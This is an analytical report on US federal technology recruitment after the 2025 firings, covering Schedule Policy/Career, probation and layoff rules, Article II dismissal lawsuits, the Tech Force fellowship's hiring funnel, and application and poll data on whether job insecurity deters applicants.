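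OPM also pointed to federal benefits, worth $31.70 an hour for employees with a bachelor's degree, compared with $22.00 for similar private-sector workers. This is a reasonable answer for someone planning a government career, but much of the difference comes from a pension that an engineer on a two-year tour will never collect.

OPM replied that it would be "a positive result" if people left because their jobs lacked security, since this would open those jobs to people more committed to the president's agenda and less concerned about job security. This argument defends the schedule even if it deters some applicants. An administration might welcome that trade-off for a policy adviser, but the benefit is harder to see when the job requires someone who can secure a payment system and only a few qualified people have applied.

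The rule's regulatory analysis includes no cost for harder recruitment. OPM expects 7.3 percent of the affected staff to leave voluntarily in the first year. This is the historical rate for senior grades, so OPM assumes that the schedule will not cause more people to leave. It estimates a one-time cost of $27.9 million and savings of $13.2 million a year from handling about 112 dismissals more quickly.

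Those savings are small compared with the payroll. At the GS-14 salary OPM uses, 50,000 jobs cost about $8 billion a year before benefits. If agencies had to raise pay by even 0.2 percent to fill them, the extra cost would exceed the savings. OPM expects much larger gains from better performance but says it has no reasonable basis for estimating them. Its conclusion that the schedule is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on benefits it could not estimate and on its assumption that the effect on recruitment would be close to zero.

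### The case for easier dismissal

Reformers argue that removing poor performers faster would make government a better place to work and so attract able people. Only a quarter of federal supervisors are confident that they could remove an employee for poor performance, and only two-fifths for serious misconduct, according to Merit Systems Protection Board research that OPM cites. Agencies dismiss about a quarter of 1 percent of tenured staff a year for either reason. Research by the consulting firm McKinsey, which a commenter sent to OPM, suggests that an underperforming employee can reduce a team's productivity by 30 percent.

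The argument is plausible for software teams, where engineers have to work with each other's code. An engineer from a well-run company may worry less about being fired than about spending two years fixing a colleague's mistakes. A manager's power to dismiss people makes the job more attractive to such an engineer, provided the manager can tell good engineers from bad ones.

OPM also argues from history. When Congress introduced competitive hiring in 1883, it left most civil servants without any right to appeal a dismissal. Reformers reasoned that officials would have little to gain from dismissing someone if they could not give the job to a supporter. This argument answers the fear of patronage well, but it works less well when officials want to shrink an agency or remove particular people, because they don't need to fill the vacancy. The dismissals of February 2025, for example, took place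 during a hiring freeze.

Those dismissals also weaken OPM's assurance that good employees have little to fear, because agencies gave false performance reasons for them. Faster dismissal attracts able people only if they expect managers to use it on weak performers.

Several states have made some or all of their employees at-will, so their experience could be used to test the reformers' claim. OPM relies on a 2014 study by Kim and Kellough, who surveyed personnel directors in Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Kansas, Missouri and South Carolina. About one in seven directors thought at-will employment discouraged staff from speaking up, while a majority thought it did not. A group of Democratic state attorneys general instead cited a 2006 study of Florida, done soon after the state made most of its managers at-will. Some managers there said employees had become less willing to speak out, and others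 disagreed.

These studies are about candor, and neither, as OPM describes them, measured whether better people applied for state jobs or whether good employees stayed. Kim and Kellough also asked the officials who run personnel systems, who may never hear from an employee who kept quiet or a candidate who applied elsewhere. OPM is right that its critics gave no concrete examples of harm from the at-will states, and those states still hire people. The evidence counts against predictions of disaster, but it doesn't support the reformers' claim that the changes will attract able applicants.

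Neither study covered an employer that had just dismissed 25,000 recent hires. At-will employment may do little harm where managers rarely abuse it, but much more where applicants have recently seen them abuse it.

### Probation and layoffs

The executive order on probation, which Trump signed in April 2025, affects far more technologists. It introduced the written certification that CAISI's recruits need to keep their jobs, and it covers both probation in the competitive service and the equivalent trial period in the excepted service.

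Someone on a two-year tour had few appeal rights to begin with, so the formal loss is modest. The order matters to them because an agency can now end their job by taking no action. One benefit of the order is that managers must assess every recruit, and an engineer who passes has a written statement that the agency wanted to keep them.

The layoff rules that OPM proposed in March 2026 and put into effect that September could help some technologists. They rank performance above length of service, so if ratings are fair, an excellent engineer with only a few years in government now has a better chance of staying than a mediocre colleague who has served longer.

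The change does not help people in their initial probation, whom agencies no longer rank, and it helps little when an agency abolishes a whole office, as happened to 18F. It also makes the annual rating much more important, so a recruit may worry more about who will write it after the next change of leadership.

### The essay questions

In May 2025 OPM also added four short essay questions to federal job applications. One asks how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, which may deter engineers who object to them. The extra writing may deter others, regardless of their politics, when a software company asks only for a résumé.

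Even when the questions are optional and unscored, as they were for CAISI's Frontier Assessment team, a wary applicant may wonder who reads the answers. These questions are in some tension with the ban on pledges for Schedule Policy/Career jobs, but the two are compatible if answering is optional and the answers do not affect who gets the job.

### Dismissals under the president's constitutional powers

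The administration has also claimed the power to dismiss civil servants without moving them into Schedule Policy/Career. In some dismissals it has cited only Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, and has bypassed the removal procedures that Congress enacted. If courts accepted this claim in full, many senior civil servants would be at-will employees, even if they were hired under job notices that offered protection from removal.

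The best-known case is Maurene Comey's. She had been a federal prosecutor for ten years and is the daughter of James Comey, the former FBI director whom Trump regards as an enemy. The Justice Department dismissed her in July 2025 despite consistently excellent reviews. CBS News reported that in April 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that she could sue in federal court rather than go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, because the government had relied on the Constitution alone. On 26 October he held the dismissal unlawful and awarded her back pay, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026). He wrote that the government's position "flies in the face of nearly two centuries of Supreme Court precedent". The department said it would appeal.

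Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, won a similar ruling in July. After her dismissal but before that ruling, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president must be able to remove his "subordinates". That case concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, a principal officer who answers directly to the president. In Comans's case, Judge Michael Nachmanoff relied on an 1886 precedent about a naval cadet engineer to decide that Congress could still protect lower-ranking officials. Baker and colleagues agree with him but expect the question to reach the Supreme Court soon.

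The disputed power concerns "inferior officers", people who exercise significant legal authority under a superior's supervision. Most technologists are not officers. Baker and colleagues explain that the test is whether a statute or regulation gives the official power to make decisions, and that rank, staff size and budget are not decisive. Comans supervised about 450 people and administered a budget of roughly $45 billion, yet whether she was an officer was a close question. A developer or model evaluator would almost certainly count as an ordinary employee, but a chief information officer whose approval the law requires for certain purchases might count as an inferior officer.

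The more practical worry is where a dismissed employee can challenge the dismissal. The Merit Systems Protection Board has held that it cannot hear the case of anyone the agency can characterize as an inferior officer, and the president can now remove the board's members at will. When Comans first appealed to the board, the government argued that the board had no jurisdiction. After she sued, the government argued that her case belonged before the board. Courts have let such cases proceed, most recently that of an immigration judge (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

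Comey waited 15 months for her ruling and Comans about 17. By then Comey was in private practice and no longer wanted to return. A technologist on a two-year term who won after a similar wait would have only a few months of the term left.

### What an applicant is likely to notice

Technologists' job protections now vary widely by type of job. The table shows the formal protections in late 2026, leaving aside the constitutional claim.

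| Technologist | What the agency needs for a dismissal | Appeal outside the agency | Treatment in a layoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recruit in initial probation | Can let the job end by not certifying it | Limited, to OPM | Not ranked |
| Career engineer past probation | Cause or unacceptable performance | Merit Systems Protection Board | Ranked first by performance |
| Manager on Schedule Policy/Career | No stated cause | None | Layoff rules should still apply, according to OPM |

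A career engineer who has completed probation keeps most of the old protection against individual dismissal. Trump has placed 8,000 jobs in Schedule Policy/Career, but OPM planned for 50,000, so many more employees could lose protection. The administration's constitutional claim could remove protection from even more, but it has used the claim mainly against employees such as prosecutors and immigration judges, and has lost in the cases of Comey and Comans.

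Most engineering jobs are outside the rule, but applicants are unlikely to read it closely enough to learn this. Many will have seen headlines about career employees losing their protections and may assume the job they want is affected. The schedule could then deter people it does not cover, although agencies could correct the mistake with a sentence in the job notice. Agencies would find it harder to reassure applicants about the probation clause, which appears in the notice and does apply to them.

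The dismissals agencies have already made are probably more vivid to job candidates than changes to the rules. Agencies did not need any of these new powers to dismiss thousands of recruits in February 2025, because the old rules already gave probationary employees very little protection. Repealing Schedule Policy/Career would therefore leave a newly hired engineer about as exposed as before. Candidates who ask former colleagues about government work will hear who lost their jobs and how, and the job's schedule will matter in few of those stories.

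## Tech Force: higher pay for a two-year term

In December 2025 OPM launched the US Tech Force to hire about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, for two years at $150,000 to $200,000. The program raised starting salaries steeply but gave recruits very little protection from dismissal, which makes it the nearest thing to a test of whether pay can make up for job insecurity. The test is rough because Tech Force also differs from earlier programs in size, publicity and links with technology companies, any of which could help explain a success.

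### An offer without permanence

OPM's director, Kupor (2025), argued in *Making Government Cool Again* the day after the launch that the government had mistakenly "sold a narrative around job stability and permanency", which made young people choose between a lifetime in the civil service and a career outside it. He thought they mostly wanted hard problems, capable colleagues and managers who would help them advance. Tech Force would offer these for two years and then hold a recruiting fair where fellows could meet private employers.

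OPM launched the program with partners including Apple, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, and MeriTalk counted 37 companies by June 2026. The companies provide training, lend engineering managers and are due to recruit at the fair. Kupor predicted in a television interview, reported by MeriTalk, that Mark Zuckerberg and other executives would be clamoring for people who had completed their two years. But he said the companies had made no firm hiring commitments, according to Euronews (2025). The program therefore offers fellows only an introduction to industry employers, and the value of that introduction will be hard to judge until the first fellows finish in the spring of 2028.

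The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026), a bulletin for its personnel offices, sets out the legal terms. Fellows are hired under Schedule A(r), which 18F also used and which gives them no right to another federal job. The department can extend an appointment to a total of four years, but it can end one early for misconduct, poor work, completion of the project or "administrative reasons", a phrase that could cover a change of priorities. Most fellows who serve only two years will leave before they gain full rights of appeal.

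In return, fellows start at a high grade. Commerce normally appoints them at GS-14, a grade for senior specialists, and can pay people with superior qualifications more than the grade's first step. The first fellow started work at OPM in May 2026, having graduated from college the year before, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year*. On $150,000, a recent graduate would earn about as much as the median developer at a software publisher did in 2024. Tech Force thus closes most of the pay gap at the start of a career, one of the two points where federal salaries had lagged furthest behind.

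OPM runs the first half of the hiring process. People register on the program's website and receive a link to the application, or a partner company nominates them through a separate track whose job announcements don't appear in public searches. OPM gives applicants a standardized technical test, reviews their résumés and interviews them. It puts those who pass on a "shared certificate", a list from which any participating agency can hire, though OPM cannot require agencies to do so. The agency may interview candidates again, then makes the offer, arranges the background check and pays the salary.

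### Two older fellowships

The US Digital Corps, which GSA has run since 2021, also recruits early-career technologists for two years. They start at GS-9. The starting salary usually quoted for Washington, $86,000, dates from 2023 and includes a recruitment bonus, according to the Corps. The bonus totals half a year's starting salary, most of it paid in the first year. The lowest advertised Tech Force salary is 74 percent higher than the $86,000 figure.

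The Digital Corps, by contrast, offered a way into permanent work. MeriTalk reported that 95 percent of the graduates from its first class of 40 planned to stay in career civil service jobs. In 2024 the Corps received more than 2,000 applications, its highest total, and took on 70 fellows (GSA, 2024). It took no new class in 2025 because of the hiring freeze, a GSA spokesperson told Nextgov. The missing class does not show that young technologists had lost interest, since there were no places to apply for.

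Most of the U.S. Digital Corps fellows who graduated in the summer of 2026 stayed on in longer-term federal jobs at ordinary federal pay. They were young technologists with marketable skills, and they had seen the mass firings of 2025 up close. Kuang (2026), in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort*, reports that 87 percent of the 71 graduates were continuing in full-time government jobs. Kuang directs the program, and the percentage leaves out anyone who quit before graduating. But about as many people graduated as were hired in 2024, so few can have dropped out unless the class also included fellows from earlier years.

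In practice, Tech Force more closely resembles the Presidential Management Fellows (PMF) program, which the administration abolished in 2025. That program recruited early-career staff in many fields for two years at GS-9, GS-11 or GS-12, according to the PMF Program. OPM vetted the finalists, and agencies decided whether to hire them. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that Tech Force largely repeats this arrangement.

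Even before the 2025 firings, being on the program's central list of approved candidates did not guarantee a federal job. On average, half of the finalists in its last ten years never got one. LawAI attributes this partly to the $8,000 fee agencies paid OPM for each finalist they hired, and partly to slow hiring, which may have led finalists to take other work.

### From 35,000 names to 500 engineers

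Reports about Tech Force often mix up people who registered, applied, were selected and started work. About a week after the launch, The Blaze's *25,000 Americans apply for just 1,000 jobs at new federal Tech Force* reported at least 25,000 applicants, but those people had almost certainly only registered their interest. By March, after the deadline, just under 10,000 had applied, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates*.

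In the table, "listed" means that OPM had approved the candidates and offered them to agencies, "hired" that an agency had selected them, and "onboarded" that they had started work. The April count comes from FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*, and the May figures come from FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) and Nextgov/FCW. The source for early June is a memo to agency heads, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026). The last two figures come from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

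| Date | Stage | People |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Expressed interest | at least 25,000 |
| Mid-January 2026 | Expressed interest | over 35,000 |
| March 2026 | Applied | just under 10,000 |
| Mid-April 2026 | Listed | 717 |
| Late May 2026 | Hired | 180 to 200 |
| Late May 2026 | Onboarded | about 10 |
| 2 June 2026 | Listed | 911 |
| June 2026 | Onboarded | about 60 |
| 17 November 2026 | Onboarded | about 500 |

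The goal was 1,000, which Kupor had hoped to reach as early as the end of March.

More than 25,000 people registered but did not apply. Some may have had second thoughts about working for the federal government. Registering required no commitment, so others were probably just curious, ineligible or unwilling to fill in a federal application. OPM has not published a survey of them, so the drop from registrations to applications is weak evidence for any explanation.

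Tech Force still had about ten applications for every place. The Digital Corps had about 29 per place in 2024, but it offered only 70 places, and Tech Force attracted nearly five times as many applications in total. The higher salary, White House publicity and the weak market for junior programmers probably all helped, but application totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

About one applicant in ten had reached a list by June. The rest may have failed the technical test, lacked the required experience or dropped out. The number of applications could hide a shortage of strong applicants, because 10,000 applications would easily fill 1,000 posts if one in five applicants passed, but would barely fill them if one in ten did.

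Most of the shortfall in mid-2026 arose after candidates were placed on the lists but before they started work. Kupor described the 911 as available to be hired. If that total included the 200 or so whom agencies had already selected, about 700 approved candidates were still waiting. If it did not, all 911 were waiting, and OPM had already found more than enough people to meet its goal.

In January, Kupor expected a shortage of candidates. "Our big challenge is supply," he said, adding that the Internal Revenue Service would take 1,000 people the next day if he could find them. Less than five months later, he was urging the head of every agency to hire the candidates he had.

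It is less clear which stage of hiring accounted for the remaining gap in November. By then OPM had recruited cybersecurity specialists and engineers for the Pentagon, but FedScoop's report gives no new totals for people listed or hired. Some of the missing 500 may have accepted jobs and been waiting for clearance. About 85 people a month started work between late May and mid-November. At that rate, Tech Force would reach 1,000 in the spring of 2027, more than a year after Kupor's first target date.

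In its first year, Tech Force put about twice as many technologists to work as Biden's AI hiring drive, which had brought in about 250 people after a year. But Tech Force has replaced only about one in 39 of the technologists who left the government in 2025.

### Why agencies were slow

Officials mostly blame procedure. Kupor, a former venture capitalist, told Nextgov/FCW that federal hiring was a "heavyweight process" and that agencies were not used to choosing from a central list. Agencies' personnel officers were also confused about which rules applied. Laid-off federal employees normally get priority for other federal jobs they qualify for, and OPM had to explain that this did not apply to Tech Force. An engineer laid off when GSA closed 18F would therefore get no priority for a similar Tech Force job.

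Dawn Zimmer, chief information officer at the Energy Department, said that if Tech Force sent her 300 people, her personnel office might need a month to bring them in, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*. Eric Sidle, who holds the same post at Housing and Urban Development, said in late May that he would hire 50 to 100 candidates if he could. His department was only then starting background checks on the people it had picked.

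OPM released its first lists in March, but only about 60 people had started by June, so a month of paperwork cannot account for the whole delay. Background checks probably account for more of it. LawAI puts the usual wait for a security clearance at two to six months or longer, and recommends interim clearances so that people can start sooner. Agencies also had to pay the salaries from their existing budgets, because Tech Force had no funding of its own. In his June memo, Kupor listed funding and the difficulty of assembling interview panels among the barriers.

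Pete Waterman, who runs FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, blamed veterans' preference for hampering tech recruiting. In a LinkedIn post, he called it "brutally unfair" when taken to extremes and said Tech Force would not let his team consider anyone else until it had made offers to all the veterans. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026) reported that GSA had put him on leave, which FedScoop later described as temporary. Technologists may have learned more about the security of federal jobs from GSA's reaction than from Waterman's complaint.

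Under the procedure in Commerce's bulletin, OPM applies veterans' preference only after candidates have passed the tests and interviews, so every veteran on a list is already qualified. The preference should therefore affect who is hired more than how many are hired. It can reduce the total only if a manager leaves a post empty, which might happen if the manager needs an experienced cloud engineer and none of the listed veterans has that background.

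Jenny Mattingley of the Partnership for Public Service told Government Executive that the administration's cuts were probably also slowing hiring because they had removed many personnel staff. If she is right, the cuts hurt recruitment even if they scared no one away, because willing candidates had to wait for the remaining staff to process their applications.

### Whether the layoffs put off the best candidates

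The Partnership's warning that the upheaval of 2025 may have put off top candidates is compatible with all of this. The organization made that forecast in January 2026, before anyone knew how many people would apply. According to MeriTalk, its president, Max Stier, told reporters that hiring good technologists would be harder for an administration that had shut down earlier programs with the same purpose. He also doubted that an outside group that "parachutes in for a short period of time" could bring lasting improvement without investment in existing staff.

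The 10,000 applications are evidence against the broader claim that the firings had made federal technology jobs unattractive to nearly everyone. They don't show whether the Partnership is right about top candidates, who have the most alternatives and may be the first to stay away, even when a program has ten applicants for every place.

Opinions of the candidates' quality vary. Sam Corcos, the Treasury's chief information officer, wrote in April that he had recruited more than 100 people from "likely the strongest pool of technical talent ever assembled in government". Sidle found the candidates impressive. Both men were recruiting from the program and had reason to speak well of it. Someone familiar with Tech Force told Nextgov/FCW that the applicants lacked the experience and skills typical of a GS-14. OPM had put early-career engineers in a senior grade, so this shortfall was inevitable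 and is weak evidence that better candidates had not applied.

OPM uses commercial coding tests, so it could check the quality of its applicants more directly by comparing their scores with those of people applying for similar jobs at private companies. Low scores even at a salary of $150,000 would strengthen the Partnership's case, though they could also mean that the strongest young engineers had better-paid offers elsewhere.

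Slow hiring makes it harder to tell whether fear of being fired keeps good candidates away, because delays drive away the same people. Someone who applied by the February deadline and was still waiting in June had probably looked for other work, and the best candidates would have found it soonest. An agency manager would see only that they had gone, and could not easily check a claim by former officials that fear of being fired was the reason.

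### What refused offers would show

Candidates who turned down a firm offer would provide better evidence. They had applied and passed the tests, so their refusals could not be due to lack of interest or ability. If nearly everyone accepted, job insecurity would matter little to those who apply. If many refused, agencies could ask whether they objected to the salary, the fixed term, the location, the administration or the delay.

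Some of these figures should exist, because in June Kupor told agencies' personnel chiefs to track offers, refusals, the time taken to fill each post and any obstacles. But OPM had published no refusal rate for Tech Force by early December 2026. Its officials have given only totals for people listed, hired and onboarded, which are consistent with many refusals or almost none.

A refusal rate for Tech Force would still mean little without the 2024 rate for the Digital Corps, a fellowship meant to lead to a permanent job, whose candidates had no recent mass firing in mind. It would also help to know how long each candidate had waited for an offer. If refusals were common among people who got an offer within weeks, the likelier explanation would be objections to the job itself, whereas slow hiring would be the cause if refusals rose mainly with the length of the wait.

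Even complete records of this kind would leave out anyone too worried about job security to apply. Learning about those people would require a survey of technologists outside government, or an experiment in which OPM advertised similar jobs with different terms. OPM has some room to run such an experiment, since agencies can already extend fellows' appointments from two years to four. It could promise four years from the start in some advertisements, at the same salary, and see whether more people applied.

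### Why a short job may need less security

A fixed term limits what a fellow can lose. A fellow dismissed after six months loses the remaining 18 months of the job. A career employee dismissed at the same point loses a job that might have lasted 20 years, along with much of a future pension that a two-year fellow would not have earned.

Tech Force fellows know from the start that their jobs will end, whereas many of the recruits fired in February 2025 had thought that good work would keep them employed. Kupor told Federal News Network that people at the fellows' stage of life do not think in terms of "a 30 or 40-year career" with one employer. If he is right, job security was worth little to them, and the government gives up little by no longer promising it.

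The timing also protects the first fellows from a change of president, the event that upended USDS. Anyone who started by November 2026 will finish by November 2028, before the next presidential inauguration in January 2029. Only people who start after 20 January 2027, or whose agencies extend their terms, are due to serve under another president. Changes of agency leadership could still affect the first fellows, as they did staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center.

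Company managers who join temporarily risk even less. They take unpaid leave from their employers, and the Justice Department has approved a plan that lets them keep stock they have earned but do not yet own. If an agency dismissed them, they could return to their companies, so their job security comes from their private employers. Ethics experts worry about conflicts of interest, and the Commerce Department bars fellows from matters that would affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. Few managers had joined by late May, when three or four were completing the hiring process and about 15 others were waiting for a suitable agency.

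Short terms make some other fears worse. Fellows have little time to finish a project and no control over what happens to it afterwards, so those who fear their work will be undone have more reason to hesitate. They also depend for their next job on companies that have promised only to consider them. If the market for junior programmers is still weak in 2028, a recruiting fair may not lead to a job.

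Tech Force shows that several hundred technologists will accept an insecure federal job when it pays well and lasts two years. It is much weaker evidence of whether higher pay would persuade people who want security to give it up, because many of them will have ruled out a two-year job before looking at the salary. High pay may also be unnecessary for some recruits. Kupor's June memo reported 369 approved candidates for ordinary IT specialist posts at GS-9 or GS-11, which pay far less, although those posts have different requirements and are spread across ten cities.

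### NASA, the Pentagon and permanent jobs

OPM has since tried to make the work itself a bigger part of the offer. In March 2026 it launched NASA Force, which recruits only for NASA. That summer it added War Force, which sought hundreds of engineers to work with military units on AI and other software. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* appealed to applicants' patriotism and promised work directly supporting troops. The posts lasted two years and paid up to nearly $200,000, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump administration announces ‘War Force’ effort*.

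Candidates on a general list must agree to work for the federal government before they know which agency would hire them. Candidates for NASA Force know the mission in advance, which should help recruit people who would gladly build software for a space telescope but not for immigration enforcement. In November Kupor said he planned more recruiting drives for single departments. But War Force may add to the delays because its recruits must qualify for a Secret or Top Secret clearance.

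OPM also put more pressure on agencies to hire. *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (Kupor, 2026), dated 30 July, told agencies to set aside posts and money for technologists. The guidance, which agencies were to work through in August, also set a target that at least a third of each agency's outside hires in the fiscal year starting that October be early in their careers. An agency that expects to miss the target has to explain why and say how it will catch up.

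Reserving money addresses one of the main obstacles Tech Force had faced. The guidance's hiring target may help less. Agencies are to make at least 60 percent of their outside selections from shared lists, but the target covers the competitive service, and Tech Force fellows enter the excepted service. As the target is worded, an agency could hire 50 fellows and none would count toward it. Kupor also asked agencies to place new jobs outside the Washington area where they could, although all three Tech Force lists in his June memo were for Washington.

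Many early-career hires under the guidance could lead to permanent work, since the guidance counts interns whom agencies later convert to regular staff. Fortune reported that OPM had already started an Early Career Talent Network in March for entry-level jobs in fields such as engineering, finance and procurement. Tech Force still has no special route into a permanent post. Fellows who want to stay have to apply for another federal job, and the people running the program do not necessarily expect them to.

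A bill in the House of Representatives would change that. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reported on 16 November that the bill's sponsor, Virginia Democrat James Walkinshaw, wanted to "open the door" to longer service. When Tech Force began, Walkinshaw welcomed the administration's interest in technologists but blamed it for forcing thousands of them out. He titled his statement on the program *Walkinshaw Statement on Trump Administration's Band-Aid Solution to Rebuild Federal Tech Talent*.

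The White House could do something similar without Congress. LawAI proposes an executive order that would let fellows who complete the program take competitive-service jobs without competing against the public, as former Peace Corps volunteers can. If this right lasted three years, a fellow could work in industry before returning to government.

Either change would make Tech Force more like the Digital Corps, but with a much higher salary. Researchers could also compare applications before and after the change. A jump after OPM added a route to permanent work would suggest that job security still matters to people whom $150,000 alone had not persuaded. Walkinshaw's bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then.

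## Whether fewer people applied after the cuts

Tech Force drew about ten applications for every place, but it began after the firings, so it has no earlier year for comparison. The ideal measure would be applications per technology opening on USAJobs, the government's main hiring site, before and after February 2025. OPM's *Federal Recruitment* (2026) tracks job announcements, not applications, and counted 13,473 open positions on 9 November 2026. The evidence about applicants therefore comes from a student job site, one large department, a foreign government and some polls.

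### Applications and openings

Vermont Public (2025) reported the figure in the first row, which comes from Handshake, a job site for college students. The Veterans Affairs rows come from The Hospitalist (2025), a medical news publication, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *After slashing federal jobs, Trump administration ramps up hiring* (2026) and the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA Workforce Dashboard* (2026). The Canadian row comes from HRD's *Federal job applications plunge nearly 30%* (2026). The last column is calculated from the two before it, and a dash marks a missing figure.

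| Employer and period | Applications | Openings | Applications per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal jobs on Handshake, spring 2025 | −40% | – | – |
| Veterans' health service, fiscal year 2025 | −44% | – | – |
| Veterans Affairs, fiscal year 2026 to early March | −50% | – | – |
| Veterans Affairs, March 2026 against March 2025 | −14% | +18% | −27% |
| Canadian federal government, year to March 2026 | almost −30% | close to −40% | about +17% |

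The large falls in the first three rows prove little by themselves, because total applications can fall while applications per job rise. This happened in Canada, where the government was also shrinking and applications dropped by more than a quarter. If federal postings on Handshake fell by more than 40 percent in early 2025, applications per posting rose there too.

The fall Handshake recorded also started from a high point. Two years earlier, Handshake reported that applications to federal employers had more than doubled in a year, while postings rose 22 percent. The class of 2024 sent 7.4 percent of its applications to government openings of all kinds, up from 5.5 percent for the class of 2023, according to Government Executive's *The class of 2024 is applying to more government jobs* (2024). Student interest in the spring of 2025 may have been returning to roughly its level before that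 rise.

The March figures from Veterans Affairs are the best evidence that people were reluctant to apply, because applications fell while openings rose. They probably understate that reluctance, because the comparison month is March 2025, and by then the department had already announced that it would cut at least 70,000 jobs. The 50 percent fall may be so much larger because it compares a later period with months that mostly came before the February dismissals.

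Nearly four in ten of the roughly 2,000 doctors offered jobs at the Department of Veterans Affairs between January and March 2025 turned them down, four times the rate of a year earlier, according to internal records obtained by ProPublica. Many worried that the jobs were not stable. Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, has blamed salary caps for the department's trouble in hiring specialists, and told Congress that he could not match the $600,000 starting salary that anesthesiologists get elsewhere. But private hospitals already paid more in early 2024, so the pay gap is unlikely to explain why the refusal rate quadrupled within a year.

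About nine in ten of the department's employees work in its health service, so these numbers describe nurses and doctors far more than programmers. They may still be a fair guide to senior technologists, who can also find well-paid work elsewhere, but are a poorer guide to new graduates, who have fewer alternatives, and to engineers who want only a two-year job.

Federal employees started 157 percent more applications on the job site Indeed on 9 October 2025 than on 1 January, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2025). The latest rise had begun in mid-September, before that autumn's shutdown. The count covers federal workers in every occupation, so it doesn't show how many displaced engineers applied to state governments, foreign governments or companies. People looking for another job may also still be willing to take a federal one.

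### What polls can add

Polls include people who never applied, but most are about the "public sector", which includes schools, police forces and city halls as well as federal agencies.

The most careful surveys are a Harvard series. For *How do Americans view government workers?*, Wall, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) asked 1,767 adults in December 2025 and 1,680 in March 2026 how interested they were in working in the public sector within five years. The share who were "somewhat" or "very" interested fell by 4 percentage points, to about 35 percent. If interest had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6 percent of the time.

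Harvard Kennedy School announced that interest "fell sharply", a stronger claim than the paper's "may be falling". Interest fell most among Black respondents (20.5 points), people aged 55 and over (10.4) and Democrats (8.7). Among those aged 18 to 34, the group Tech Force most wants to recruit, it rose by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The first survey took place ten months after the mass dismissals, so the comparison misses any earlier drop.

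A year after the firings, respondents to the same survey still widely believed that public-sector jobs were stable. Among those aged 18 to 55, opinions of public employees' integrity predicted interest in a public career better than beliefs about pay or stability did. Only the belief that government was the best place to "make an impact" predicted it nearly as well. This fits the view that mission matters most, although people may think better of public employees because they already want a public job.

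Student surveys cover a more relevant population but have weaker baselines. In April and May 2025, the National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) surveyed students at 258 colleges, including 1,479 graduating seniors. NACE's *Class of 2025 College Grads Responded to Challenges* (2025) reports that fewer of these seniors than in earlier classes planned to work for the federal government, while more planned to join the military. Agencies had already frozen hiring by then, so some students may have given up on federal jobs they still wanted. The rise in military plans also makes it doubtful that students were avoiding the federal government altogether.

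MissionSquare, a research institute that studies public employment, later surveyed 606 students and found that 51 percent were at least somewhat interested in the public sector, according to PSHRA's *Report Gauges Undergrads’ Interest in Public Sector Careers* (2025). When asked what would affect their choice of sector, 69 percent prioritized salary, 47 percent work-life balance and 31 percent personal satisfaction. Job security was not in the top three, though it may not have been an option.

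Young people were also reluctant to take federal jobs before the cuts. *Young people think federal jobs are beneficial, but don't want them* (Government Executive, 2024) reports the results of a Partnership for Public Service poll of 1,000 young adults. In 2025, 48 percent of people aged 18 to 34 told the Partnership that presidents should be able to fill any federal job with people who agree with them. Many young adults evidently accepted political control of federal jobs, whether or not they wanted one.

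Some students did cite job insecurity as their reason for avoiding federal jobs. Kye Benford, a political science student at Purdue, told The Nation (2025) that federal work "doesn't seem very stable" amid the "purges and firings", and had turned toward state and local government. Critics of the cuts had predicted this behavior, but interviews cannot show how common it was.

### Fewer young employees

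The number of federal employees under 30 fell by an estimated 22 percent between September 2024 and January 2026, from about 206,000 to about 161,000, while the whole workforce shrank by 12 percent. The under-30 figures are calculated by applying that group's share of the workforce to totals from the Partnership for Public Service. The share fell only from 8.9 to 7.9 percent because the whole workforce was also shrinking. Employees with less than two years' experience went from 16.2 percent of the workforce to 10.3 percent during 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

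The firings and the freeze would have lowered these shares even if applications from people in their twenties had not fallen. The number of jobs reserved for student trainees also fell significantly.

The loss of trainee jobs could reduce applications later. MissionSquare found that students who had worked or volunteered in the public sector were more likely to want a full-time job there. With fewer interns, fewer people learn what the work is like. This matters most for engineering and computing students, many of whom do not realize that governments employ people in their field.

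### The scholarship students

Before the cuts began, some students had already agreed to work for the government through the CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service program, which pays for degrees in cybersecurity. Recipients have 18 months after finishing their studies to find a government job that OPM approves. If they fail, the scholarship becomes a loan that they must repay in full.

Agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services began cancelling job offers to these students in February 2025, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). The hiring freeze left them few other federal posts to apply for but did not pause their deadline. The grants often reach six figures. Many participants told CyberScoop they regretted signing up.

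That autumn OPM responded by promising a "mass deferment" of the deadlines once the government shutdown ended and saying it had not yet moved any scholar into repayment, MeriTalk reported. OPM also reminded the students of their obligation and pointed them to state, local and tribal jobs that would count toward it. In December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which lost nearly 40 percent of its workforce in 2025, invited CyberCorps students to apply for 100 places, according to Route Fifty's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* (2025).

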